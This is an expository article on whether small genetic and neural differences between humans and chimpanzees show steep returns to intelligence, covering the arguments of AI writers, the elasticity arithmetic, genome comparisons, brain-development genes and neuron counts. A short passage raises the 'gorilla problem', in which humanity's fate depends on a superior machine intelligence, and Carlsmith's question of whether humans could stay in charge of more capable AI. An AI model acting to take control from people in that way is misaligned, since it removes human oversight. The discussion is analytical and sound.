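# Small genetic and neural differences between humans and chimpanzees as evidence of steep returns to intelligence

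## What is the argument from the gap between humans and chimpanzees?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from an ape population that lived about six million years ago. They still share most of their DNA and the basic layout of their brains, but their positions in the world are very different. There are about 8 billion humans, spread across every continent, and they farm, mine and build on a scale that no other species approaches. Chimpanzees live in scattered forests and woodlands between Senegal and Tanzania. *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), the species' entry in the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List, classifies them as endangered and still declining. People hunt them and clear their habitat, and diseases such as Ebola have killed many. Their protection also depends on humans, who have passed laws against killing or trading them.

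"Power gap" here means the difference between humans and chimpanzees in numbers, range, technology and control over the environment. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this gap as evidence about minds in general. They reason that if fairly small changes to an ape's brain led from cracking nuts with stones to landing on the Moon, then small improvements in other minds, including artificial ones, might also have very large effects.

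### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The human and chimpanzee lines separated recently, by the standards of evolution.
2. The DNA of the two species differs modestly, and so do their brains.
3. Their power differs enormously.
4. The difference in power comes mainly from the difference in their minds.
5. So a modest improvement in a mind can bring an enormous gain in power.

The first premise matters because natural selection works slowly. Six million years is a short time for it to build complicated new machinery, so whatever changed in the human brain was probably fairly simple. Most of the visible results came late in that period. The genus *Homo*, which includes living humans and their closest extinct relatives, appears in the fossil record about 2.8 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* appears about 300,000 years ago, in the last 5% of the time since the split, and farming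 about 12,000 years ago, in the last 0.2%. All of these dates are approximate, and the date of the split is the least certain.

The conclusion fails without the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. Humans differ from chimpanzees in more than their minds. For example, they walk upright and have more dexterous hands. They also live in much larger and better connected groups, and it is not obvious whether this is a fact about human minds or something that human minds made possible.

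Applying the argument to AI requires the further assumption that improvements to artificial minds at or above the human level still bring returns as large as they did between ape and human. The five steps above do not establish this.

### Who has used it

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked what a mind gains by investing effort in building better minds. On one view, exponentially larger investments yield only linear gains, so an AI that tried to improve itself would soon stall. As one fact bearing on that view, he noted that humans, by many measures that matter, seem to get "more than four times the real-world return" on their intelligence that chimpanzees get on theirs. He compared this with the difference in their brains: humans have roughly four times the volume of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and six times as much prefrontal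 cortex, the region at the front. In a footnote, he warned against concluding that enlarging a chimpanzee's brain would produce a human. He thinks that most of the difference between the two brains is "algorithmic", a matter of how they process information, and that size is secondary.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) began the first chapter of *Superintelligence* with the same contrast. He credited upright posture, opposable thumbs and, crucially, "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" with a great leap in cognitive ability. In the next sentences, which are less often repeated, he wrote that this leap let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations. He said these abilities led to technology and then to denser populations, in which more people had more ideas. Changes in the brain are therefore only the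 first step in his account, and several of the later steps are social.

Other versions of the argument draw different conclusions from the same facts, including one about control. The Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity's future under a superior machine intelligence to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, describes the chimpanzee comparison as a common analogy for superhuman AI and cites Yudkowsky's 2017 use of it against the AI researcher François Chollet.

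Another version concerns speed. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo summarises the argument that human abilities grew greatly within a few million years of the split from chimpanzees, a pace "very rapid compared with previous progress", and that this gives some reason to expect AIs to improve very rapidly at some point too. Ngo found this intuitively compelling, but after working through the objections he moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress. Yudkowsky's version is about how much output rises as an input increases, while Ngo's is about how quickly output rises over time. Yudkowsky's could be true without Ngo's, because even steep returns on an input will produce slow growth if the input itself grows very slowly.

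The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, judged the version of the argument about control "suggestive, but far from airtight". He noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. He gave more weight to the objection that chimpanzees did not intentionally steer human evolution, while the people who build AI systems will control much of the process that produces them. This second objection concerns whether humans could stay in charge of a more capable agent, and does not affect the claim about returns to intelligence. The comparison with mice is relevant to that claim, and a formula makes it easier to see how.

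### Putting a number on the returns

Returns are steep when a small proportional increase in an input, such as brain size, yields a much larger proportional increase in an output, such as power. Economists measure this with an elasticity. Suppose that power P depends on brain size B as P = c × B^e, where c is a constant and e is the elasticity. Dividing the human case by the chimpanzee case removes c, and taking logarithms gives

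elasticity = ln(power ratio) / ln(brain ratio)

Doubling the brain doubles the power if the elasticity is 1 and quadruples it if the elasticity is 2. An elasticity below 1 means diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's remark about "more than four times" the return on four times the cortex amounts to the claim that the elasticity exceeds 1. That is enough to question strongly diminishing returns, as he intended, but it is a much weaker claim than step 5 above.

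If population is the measure of power, the power ratio is 32,000, since there are about 8 billion humans and, on a commonly used round figure, 250,000 chimpanzees. Assuming the human brain is three times as large, the elasticity is about 9.4, which is the natural logarithm of 32,000 (about 10.4) divided by that of 3 (about 1.1). Taken literally, this elasticity implies that a species with a brain 10% larger than another's would be about two and a half times as numerous.

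The number of chimpanzees is uncertain, but this has little effect on the elasticity. The figure of 250,000 lies within a 2003 estimate of 172,700 to 299,700. More recent estimates for the four subspecies, collected by Humle and colleagues, add up to roughly 345,000 to 470,000, partly because they include a large population in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that lay outside the previously known range. These higher numbers lower the elasticity only to about 9, because it depends on the logarithm of the count, which changes little when the count doubles. Using a brain ratio of 4 lowers it more, to about 7.5.

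The choice of what to count as power matters far more than either.

| Measure of power | Humans | Chimpanzees | Ratio | Elasticity (brain ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, round figure | 8 billion | 250,000 | 32,000 | 9.4 |
| Population, highest recent estimate | 8 billion | 470,000 | 17,000 | 8.9 |
| Range, counting all land as human | 149 million km² | 2.6 million km² | 57 | 3.7 |
| Crewed Moon landings | 6 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

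The calculated return to a larger brain falls from above 9 to below 4 when territory replaces population as the measure, even on the generous assumption that humans occupy all dry land. For the achievements people usually have in mind when they call humans dominant, the formula yields no value because the chimpanzee figure is zero. The return therefore has no definite value until someone specifies which outcome to measure.

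The formula has two deeper weaknesses. First, it attributes the whole power ratio to brain size, which is premise 4 in an extreme form. If better brain organization or accumulated knowledge also contributed, the true elasticity of power with respect to size is lower. Second, it draws a line through just two points, which cannot reveal the shape of a curve. If the mouse is added as a third point, the elasticity of population with respect to brain size is negative between mouse and chimpanzee, because a chimpanzee's brain weighs hundreds of times as much as a mouse's, yet mice are far more numerous. Population is an unfair measure across animals of such different body size, but it is hard to think of a fairer one on which chimpanzees dominate mice as humans dominate chimpanzees. Carlsmith's counterexample is therefore evidence against a single smooth law in which power rises steeply with brainpower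 everywhere, but it leaves open the possibility that something unusual happened between ape and human.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans could reflect a threshold effect, in which an outcome changes in kind or very sharply once some quantity passes a critical value. Yudkowsky's example is the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. As the team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose and then levelled off after each step. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the level kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Each neutron was now producing 1.0006 new ones on average, up from slightly fewer than one. An elasticity calculated across that last pull would be enormous and a poor guide to the effect of the earlier pulls. The same could be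 true of an elasticity calculated across the jump from chimpanzee to human.

### Three explanations of the power gap

Three broad explanations of the power gap compete, and they predict different things.

According to explanation A, human brains are better at every kind of thinking, and returns to individual ability are steep, so each increase in ability gives a great deal more power. If so, a single human should far outperform a single ape on every kind of problem, including problems about space, quantity and physical causes, where schooling helps little. Test results showing that adult apes do as well as young children on some of these problems would be evidence against explanation A, at least in its simple form.

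Explanation B attributes the gap to one new mental capacity. This could be language, or what some AI writers call a core of general intelligence, a supposed compact set of mental mechanisms that works across almost all problems. The explanation predicts a sharp difference in kind, with humans readily doing some things that no ape does even poorly. Yudkowsky's example was the number thirty-seven, a concept he thought chimpanzees could not represent at all. But he was wary of saying that humans have crossed a final threshold of generality, because many people try and fail to learn linear algebra, and a mind that could quickly form suitable concepts for almost any solvable problem would be well beyond ours. He preferred to say that human intelligence is "significantly more generally applicable" than a chimpanzee's.

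Explanation C is cumulative culture, the socially learned knowledge that people improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone. On this account, much of what looks like intelligence is knowledge inherited from earlier generations. If C is right, lone humans without that knowledge should be unimpressive, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that an unaided and uneducated human would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power should also keep growing long after brains have stopped changing, which the broad historical record supports. According to Bostrom, a few hundred thousand years ago human productive capacity took on the order of a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and in the modern world economy it takes ninety minutes. Nobody thinks brains improved at anything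 like that rate. A defender of A or B can reply that culture only released, after a delay, an ability the brain already had, so the growth figures alone do not show that C is right.

Ngo divides human intelligence into three sets of skills: general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as reading others' emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees are fairly good at the first two but seriously lack the third. If he is right, A is at best incomplete, and the dispute is mostly between B, which says the cultural skills depend on one new mental capacity, and C, which says ordinary improvements in several old capacities were enough to let knowledge build up.

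The explanations can also work together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Yudkowsky imagined chimpanzees with brain-computer interfaces that let them transfer skills directly to one another. They would communicate better than any human but probably still would not understand linear algebra in a million years. Conversely, no single human brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity from nothing. When two factors multiply, removing either removes nearly all of the product, so there is no unique way to assign each a share of the result.

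The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks a similar gain could not happen again. He sees symbolic language and cumulative technological innovation as the decisive differences, and calls the step from having neither to having both "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Yudkowsky had already considered a numerical version of this objection. Suppose the fraction of thinking that individuals can pass on and build upon rises from 0% to 1%. A thousand individuals at 1% might then outdo a hundred million at 0%, while a thousand who shared everything might still lose to a hundred million at 1%. Nearly all of the benefit would come from the first small step, which humans have already taken. Yudkowsky replied that the printing press seems to have brought gains well above those of speech or writing, which would be odd if the first step brought most of the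 benefit. He was willing to believe that hominins had crossed thresholds, but was "extremely skeptical" that none remained.

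## How different are the two genomes, and which changes affected the brain?

Geneticists write a genome as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the chemical units of DNA. The human and chimpanzee genomes are each about three billion letters long. The claim that they are "99 percent the same" is based only on the stretches that have a clear counterpart in both species. Software lines up these stretches and counts the positions where the letters differ.

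The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005), in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*, made the first such comparison across whole genomes, using DNA from a captive male called Clint. The consortium aligned about 2.4 billion letters and found that 1.23% of them differed. Over the whole genome this comes to roughly 35 million single-letter changes, or substitutions. Not all of them separate the species, because at some positions the letter also varies among humans or among chimpanzees. The consortium put that share at 14–22%, which leaves a fixed difference of 1.06% or less. Two people, for comparison, differ at about 0.1% of positions, as the geneticist David Haussler explained in Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*

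### Why other counts come out higher

The 2005 data also gave a lower similarity figure of 96%, announced in *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005), a press release from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. This figure counts both substitutions and insertions and deletions, which are places where one species has letters that the other lacks. The consortium found about five million insertions and deletions, covering about 90 million letters, or roughly 3% of each genome. There are seven times as many substitutions, but insertions and deletions affect more than twice as many letters because a single mutation can add or remove thousands at once.

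The 2005 genome was a draft, and it was weakest where DNA is most repetitive. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled in nearly all the missing parts for six ape species. They found that 12.5–27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align or did not fit a simple one-to-one alignment. For example, if a sequence occurs three times in one genome and five times in another, no unique pairing exists, even if all eight copies are identical. They attributed this to fast-changing and rearranged regions and to the technical limits of aligning repetitive DNA.

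Creationist writers have presented this result as disproving the 1% figure. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) replies that the two numbers measure different things: the larger reflects how much of the genomes can be matched position by position, and the smaller how often matched letters differ. The range also covers several pairs of species, and its upper end comes from comparing humans with gorillas. For humans and chimpanzees, the gaps amount to 13.3%, according to an analysis quoted in Angry Bear's *100 years after Scopes, creationists won't let go* (2025).

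That number is easier to interpret alongside the gaps the same method finds within a species, which come to 8.8% in chimpanzees and 13.8% in gorillas. Yoo and colleagues sequenced one animal per species, so these figures compare the two copies of the genome inside a single ape. By this measure, a gorilla's two copies differ more from each other than a human genome does from a chimpanzee's, although imperfections in the gorilla assembly may have inflated its figure. Humans also vary a good deal. The Natural Historian's *Apples, Oranges, and Genomes* (2026) points out that only 92–93% of one complete human genome has an identical one-to-one match in other human genomes, compared with about 88% for a chimpanzee in the same alignment.

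| What the count includes | Human and chimpanzee | Within one species |
|---|---|---|
| Differing letters in aligned stretches | 1.2% | 0.1% (humans) |
| Differing letters plus insertions and deletions, 2005 draft | about 4% | – |
| Letters without an identical one-to-one match, complete genomes | about 12% | 7–8% (humans) |
| Gaps only, complete genomes | 13.3% | 8.8% (chimpanzees), 13.8% (gorillas) |

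The last two rows come from different alignment software, which is why the count of gaps alone is slightly higher than the count that also includes differing letters.

None of these percentages measures how differently the two species work. Much of the unmatched DNA consists of short repeated sequences whose length varies among healthy individuals. The Natural Historian cites one Han Chinese genome with about 330 million letters, a tenth of the total, that are missing from the standard complete human genome, and doesn't suggest that the person is unusual. The consortium concluded that most of the substitutions reflect genetic drift, the chance spread of mutations that make little or no difference to survival. Science News' *Chimps to People*, a report on the 2005 results, put up to 3 million of the differing letters, less than a tenth of the total, in genes and other functional DNA.

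Premise 2, that the DNA of the two species differs modestly, is therefore true if it refers to the letters in matching stretches. But it has limited use unless we know which letters changed and what they do.

### Genes, switches and fast-changing regions

Human and chimpanzee proteins are very similar. The consortium compared 13,454 pairs of matching genes, the stretches of DNA that carry the instructions for proteins, and found that 29% of the proteins were identical. The typical protein differed by two amino acids, the units from which cells build proteins, one that changed in the human line and one in the chimpanzee line.

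Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson had already seen this pattern in 1975, with much cruder methods. They reported that the human and chimpanzee proteins then available for study were on average more than 99% identical, which seemed too similar to explain how different the animals are. They proposed instead that "regulatory mutations account for the major biological differences between humans and chimpanzees". Regulatory mutations affect when, where and how strongly a gene is active, without changing the protein itself. For example, an embryo that makes the same protein for a few days longer can grow a larger organ.

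The quotation comes from *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced when considering human population* by Mier, Andrade-Navarro and Morett (2025), who tried to count the protein differences that are truly specific to humans. They began with 122,490 positions where the standard human and chimpanzee sequences had different amino acids. They discarded every position where any person in a large database carried the chimpanzee version, or where another primate shared the human one, along with some likely alignment errors. This left 6,210 positions in 4,475 proteins, a cut of 95%. The filter is probably too strict because it had no minimum frequency, so one person with a rare mutation back to the ancestral amino acid was enough to remove a change that nearly everyone else carries. Even so, thousands of protein changes remain, so King and Wilson's proposal describes where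 most of the important changes lie and does not rule out the rest.

Switches are harder to find than genes, because no simple code marks them. One method is to look for DNA that hardly changed across many species and then changed quickly in humans. If selection preserved a sequence for tens of millions of years, it probably had a function, and a burst of change may mean that the function changed. Geneticists call these sequences human accelerated regions, or HARs. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) reports about 3,000 HARs, averaging 260 letters in length, so together they make up less than 0.03% of the genome. About 96% lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Almost half appear to be enhancers, switches that raise a gene's activity in particular tissues at particular times.

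That search misses any switch that evolved from DNA with no earlier function. A newer search drops the requirement of past conservation and looks for the places that changed most. In its first version, geneticists compared the human genome with a reconstruction of the last common ancestor's and picked out segments with at least 29 mutations in 500 letters, about ten times the number expected from the average rate on the human line. They found 1,581 such regions, called human ancestor quickly evolved regions (HAQERs).

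When the search moved to complete genomes, 525 of the regions on the original list no longer qualified. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025) found that many of these regions vary among living people, and that the earlier search had counted this variation as a difference between species. They compared 20 complete genomes and identified 1,596 regions where all the sampled humans differ from the common ancestor. These regions mutate unusually fast, which explains part of their divergence. But they have diverged more than their mutation rate predicts, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that selection favoured some of the changes long ago.

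The same search found 2,517 such regions in chimpanzees and 2,403 in bonobos, so rapid change in some part of the genome is ordinary among apes. Chimpanzees have more of these regions than humans do, but they did not evolve human-level intelligence.

Few HAQERs have a known function in the brain. In *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development*, Abeykoon, Dzikowski and colleagues (2025) grew cells from the developing human cortex and found that only 50 of the original 1,581 HAQERs were open, meaning that the cell's machinery could reach the DNA. They then silenced each of the 50 in turn. In the more permissive of two analyses, 26 of them lowered the activity of at least one nearby gene when silenced. This shows that human cells use those regions today, but not that the human-specific letters caused this activity. In macaque cells, 22 of the 50 were also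 open.

### The best-tested changes

Geneticists have listed many genetic changes that may have affected the human brain, but have tested few of them. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* (Rosas, Szombathy and Szigeti, 2026) went through a published catalogue of 856 human-specific variants and found that researchers had studied the effect of the human version for only a limited number of genes.

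Most of the tested changes concern how the cortex grows. In an embryo, stem cells called radial glia line the inner surface of the future cortex. Each usually divides into another stem cell and a basal progenitor, which moves outward and can divide again before its descendants become neurons. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes a dramatic expansion of these basal progenitors in primates and several other large-brained mammals. More rounds of division produce more neurons, especially in the upper layers of the cortex, which form last. A mutation that slightly prolongs this process can therefore have a visible effect.

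**ARHGAP11B** arose about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. A later change of one letter in the copy, from C to G, makes cells cut the gene's message differently and gives the resulting protein a new tail of 47 amino acids. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put the gene into the brains of mouse embryos. Basal progenitors multiplied, and in about half the cases the normally smooth mouse cortex began to fold. Huttner's group and Japanese colleagues later added the gene to marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is nearly smooth, and the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex. The most direct comparison with chimpanzees used organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Blocking the protein in human organoids reduced the number of basal progenitors to about the level in chimpanzee organoids.

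**NOTCH2NL** also began as a partial copy of a gene, NOTCH2, which helps to keep stem cells dividing. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken versions of the copy. On the human line, three to four million years ago, DNA from the intact gene overwrote the damaged part of the copy and made it work. Haussler's group reported in 2018 that human organoids without NOTCH2NL formed neurons too early, which uses up stem cells that could have kept dividing. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains the NOTCH2NL genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones. The stretch contains other genes too, so NOTCH2NL may not be the only cause.

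Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, tested NOTCH2NLB, one of the NOTCH2NL genes, together with the neighbouring gene NBPF14 in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids. NOTCH2NLB enlarged the pool of founding stem cells. NBPF14 changed the angle at which those cells divide, so that more of their offspring left the pool and became basal progenitors. With both genes active, the number of basal progenitors increased while the founding pool kept renewing itself. Experiments that add one gene at a time would miss such combined effects.

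**SRGAP2C** affects connections between neurons more than the number of neurons. This shortened copy of the gene SRGAP2 appeared about 2.4 million years ago, not long after the first fossils of the genus *Homo*. Its protein sticks to the original protein and disables it, so dendritic spines, the small protrusions where neurons receive signals, mature more slowly and become more numerous. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that when mice had SRGAP2C in their cortical neurons, those neurons received more connections from within the cortex. The mice were also better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

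HARE5 is a DNA switch about 1,200 letters long that controls FZD8, a gene for a protein that receives growth signals. Since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, it has collected 10 substitutions in humans and 6 in chimpanzees, according to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*. In an early experiment, mice in which the human version controlled FZD8 grew a larger cortex than mice with the chimpanzee version. But *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that the method did not control for where the added DNA landed in the mouse genome, which can affect how active that DNA is.

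Jing Liu, Debra Silver and colleagues at Duke University dealt with this problem in 2025 by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version, in its normal place. The mice grew a larger cortex with more neurons. ZME Science put the increase at about 6%. That figure compares human HARE5 with the mouse version, and mice and humans have been evolving apart for far longer than six million years. To compare humans with chimpanzees, the team used cultured cells and found that four of the human letters made HARE5 more active and the stem cells divide more. Silver told SciTechDaily that the effects of "just four changes in one transcriptional enhancer" were subtle.

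The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If each change added 6% and the effects multiplied, tripling the size would take about 19 changes (ln 3 / ln 1.06). Nobody knows whether effects in mice carry over to humans at that strength or whether they multiply, but the calculation suggests a sizeable number of moderate changes. The same laboratory has since linked another accelerated region, HAR1984, to the growth of the cortex. In *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis*, Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that HAR1984 affects how DNA folds in the nucleus, and so which switches touch which genes.

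FOXP2 is the most famous of these genes and now the weakest case for a single decisive mutation. People with one damaged copy have serious trouble controlling the movements of speech. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids, both changed on the human line. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard, Svante Pääbo and colleagues also reported signs of a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years. In a sweep, a useful mutation spreads so fast that the DNA around it spreads too, leaving that part of the genome unusually uniform. A recent sweep at a gene for speech seemed to date the origin of language. The 2005 chimpanzee project seemed to lend some support. The Broad Institute's *Comparison of human and chimpanzee genomes reveals striking similarities and differences* listed a moderately strong signal in the region containing FOXP2, but that region also contains CFTR, the gene behind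 cystic fibrosis, and the signal did not identify which gene was responsible.

Later evidence undermined the case for a recent sweep. Neanderthal DNA codes for the same two amino acids, so the changes are older than *Homo sapiens*. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and colleagues repeated the analysis with hundreds of genomes from many populations and found no sign of a recent sweep. The earlier result came from the original sample of 20 people, few of whom were African. Mixing Africans with the descendants of people who had left Africa creates a pattern that looks like selection. The two amino acids may still matter. Mice with the human version make slightly different calls, grow longer branches on some neurons, and in some tasks turn a learned action into a habit sooner. This suggests an effect on motor learning, which speech needs, but it falls far short of explaining grammar.

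### What these experiments cannot show about thinking

Organoids have no body or experience, and they never mature into working brains. They can show that a gene makes stem cells divide more, but not whether the extra neurons would improve thinking. The marmoset experiment ended before birth, partly for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

Mice with SRGAP2C learned better, and mice with ARHGAP11B adapted more flexibly in memory tests. The study that counted the HARs also found that mice without one of them, HAR123, were worse at adjusting when a task changed. All of these are changes in performance on tasks that ordinary mice can already do. They fit explanation A, on which human brains are better at every kind of thinking. But a mouse could hardly reveal a capacity such as language, even if the gene for it worked perfectly, because the mouse lacks most of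 what the gene would act on. Removing HAR123 shows that mice need this switch, but reveals little about what the human version does differently.

Raising chimpanzees with the human versions of these DNA sequences, or human children with the chimpanzee versions, would settle how the differences affect thinking. Either experiment would be indefensible, so the evidence about thinking will remain indirect.

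### How much information is in the difference?

Some people take the small genetic difference to mean that the change in design was simple. One can make this idea more precise with a rough calculation of how many bits it would take to turn the ancestral genome into a human one, as a software update turns an old program into a new one. The figures are illustrative.

If both lines changed at the same rate, about 17.5 million of the 35 million substitutions happened on the human line. To list them, one has to say which k positions changed out of N, and which of the three other letters each became:

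bits = log₂(number of ways to choose k positions from N) + k × log₂ 3

With N at 3 billion and k at 17.5 million, this comes to about 10.5 bits per change, or 23 megabytes in total. If only one change in a hundred matters, 175,000 remain. Each of these takes about 17 bits, because sparser changes need more bits to locate, and the total is about 0.4 megabytes. Using the figure of up to 3 million differences in functional DNA gives an estimate between these two. Half of those differences, for the human line, take about 2.6 megabytes.

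These totals leave out insertions, deletions and duplications. Describing a duplication of any size takes about 12 bytes, enough to record where the copied stretch begins and ends and where the copy went. Any later mutations in the copy need listing too.

The update is small by the standards of modern software, and the inference is partly right, since whatever changed in the human brain cannot have required hundreds of megabytes of new genetic instructions. But 0.4 megabytes is about as much text as a short novel. That is enough room for either one elegant mechanism or 175,000 unrelated adjustments, and we cannot tell which from the calculation.

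It also measures only the changes to the ancestral genome, not the genome itself, which comes to about 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. That genome already built an animal that could see, remember, plan and live in a group. A few changes to such an animal might produce a human, but someone starting without that genome would need much longer.

The chimpanzee line has collected about as many substitutions as the human line, so the same formula gives it an update of about 23 megabytes too. Only the human update preceded cities and spacecraft, so the length of an update is very weak evidence of whether its effect was large or small.

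A short description can also be hard to find. The four human letters that make HARE5 more active take about 16 bytes to write down, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to change four letters in a genome of this size, and blind trial would never find the right ones. Natural selection does much better when each letter helps on its own, because it can preserve each one while the others arise. It loses this advantage when a change helps only in combination with others. Human researchers have the further advantage of a nearly complete list of the differences, available since 2005, but they still cannot say which of them made humans intelligent.

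The changes researchers have identified so far look more like many adjustments than one invention. Several genes and switches prolong the growth of the cortex, and another alters its connections. None resembles a compact new mechanism for general thought, which counts somewhat against explanation B, the view that one new capacity produced the gap. But the evidence is skewed towards genes that affect cell division and cortex size, because researchers can count dividing cells in a dish and measure the cortex of a mouse. No laboratory test detects a gene that helps a brain form abstract concepts, so such a gene could be among the 856 catalogued variants without anyone having noticed.

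## How do the two brains differ in size, neurons and wiring?

Most of the genetic changes researchers have tested enlarge the cortex, and an adult human's cortex is much larger than a chimpanzee's. The size of the difference depends on whether one compares the weight of the tissue, the number of neurons or the number of connections between them.

| Quantity | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
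| Brain weight | 1,400 g | 390 g | 3.6 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 29–38 billion (estimated) | 2.3–3 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 7.4 billion | 2.2 |
| Dendritic spines per cortical neuron | – | – | about 4 |
| Brain's share of the body's resting energy | 19–24% | 9–13% | about 2 |

The brain weights are the most reliable of these figures. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) gives an average of 1,400 g for adult humans and 390 g for chimpanzees, the latter from a study of 42 captive animals. This is a ratio of 3.6, or 3.4 using the human average of 1,325 g from *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014). "Three times" is therefore slightly low and "four times" slightly high. The two species' ranges don't overlap. The lightest brain in a sample of 1,130 people weighed 900 g, and the heaviest of the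 42 chimpanzee brains weighed 458 g.

### Counting neurons

Nobody can count billions of cells one at a time, so neuroscientists count samples and multiply. They have two main methods.

The isotropic fractionator is a method of counting brain cells by turning the tissue into a liquid. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei floating free. They stain the nuclei with a glowing dye, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in four samples of up to 100 nanolitres each. If a 100-nanolitre sample holds 100 nuclei, a millilitre holds a million, and multiplying by the volume of the liquid gives the total for the block. To measure what share of the cells are neurons,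 they use an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, so the method misses any neurons that lack NeuN.

Stereology estimates the number of neurons in the cortex from brain slices that keep the tissue's structure intact. Researchers place small three-dimensional counting frames at regular intervals in the slices, count the neurons inside them, and multiply the resulting density by the volume of the cortex. The method needs no assumptions about the shape of the cells. But tissue shrinks during preparation, which distorts the result unless researchers correct for it, and if they use too few frames, they can miss how much the density varies from place to place.

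The two methods give very different counts for whales. An earlier stereological study estimated 12.8 billion neurons in a minke whale's cortex, while Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 3.2 billion with the fractionator. They suspect that the stereologists sampled too little tissue. For the pilot whale, stereology gave more than 37 billion, over twice the human figure. The methods agree much better on chimpanzees, at least in the one region where researchers have compared them directly. Both gave about 675 million neurons for one animal's primary visual cortex.

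The human total of 86 billion is also less certain than its popularity suggests. It comes from a 2009 study of four men aged 50 to 71. Their counts averaged 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated the 95% confidence interval for the average:

86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1 / √4

This gives 73 to 99 billion neurons. A second group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, and correcting in proportion to weight would raise their average to 79 billion. But among these five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest brain (1,014 g) had 72 billion and the heaviest (1,403 g) had 63 billion. Goriely concluded that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group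 studied the women, still defended the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

The chimpanzee total in the table is an estimate, and two methods give different figures. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the human total at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans, so a chimpanzee might have 29 billion neurons or slightly fewer. But in most mammals the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, has about 4.2 neurons for each neuron in the cortex, so a chimpanzee cortex of 7.4 billion neurons would imply a total of about 38 billion.

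Cortical neurons matter more for this comparison, but their counts are even less certain. The four human studies that Pittella collected have averages of 10.2, 16.3, 16.5 and 21 billion. The chimpanzee count of 7.4 billion comes from a single female. Other chimpanzee estimates include six to seven billion, in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, and 8 billion, in Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014). Depending on the figures used, humans have between 1.3 and 3.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and about twice as many is a sensible middle value. One of the 43 people in the study with the lowest human average had 7.2 billion, slightly fewer than the chimpanzee. Differences between laboratories may explain this overlap, but it shows that the exact ratio is unreliable.

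### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Her evidence is how brain mass increases with the number of neurons, which *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared across 41 species using fractionator counts. In most mammals, a cortex with more neurons also has larger neurons, so its mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.69. In primates, the neurons are hardly any larger, and the exponent is only 1.09. Ten times as many neurons would therefore make a rodent's cortex about 49 times as heavy, but a primate's only about 12 times as heavy.

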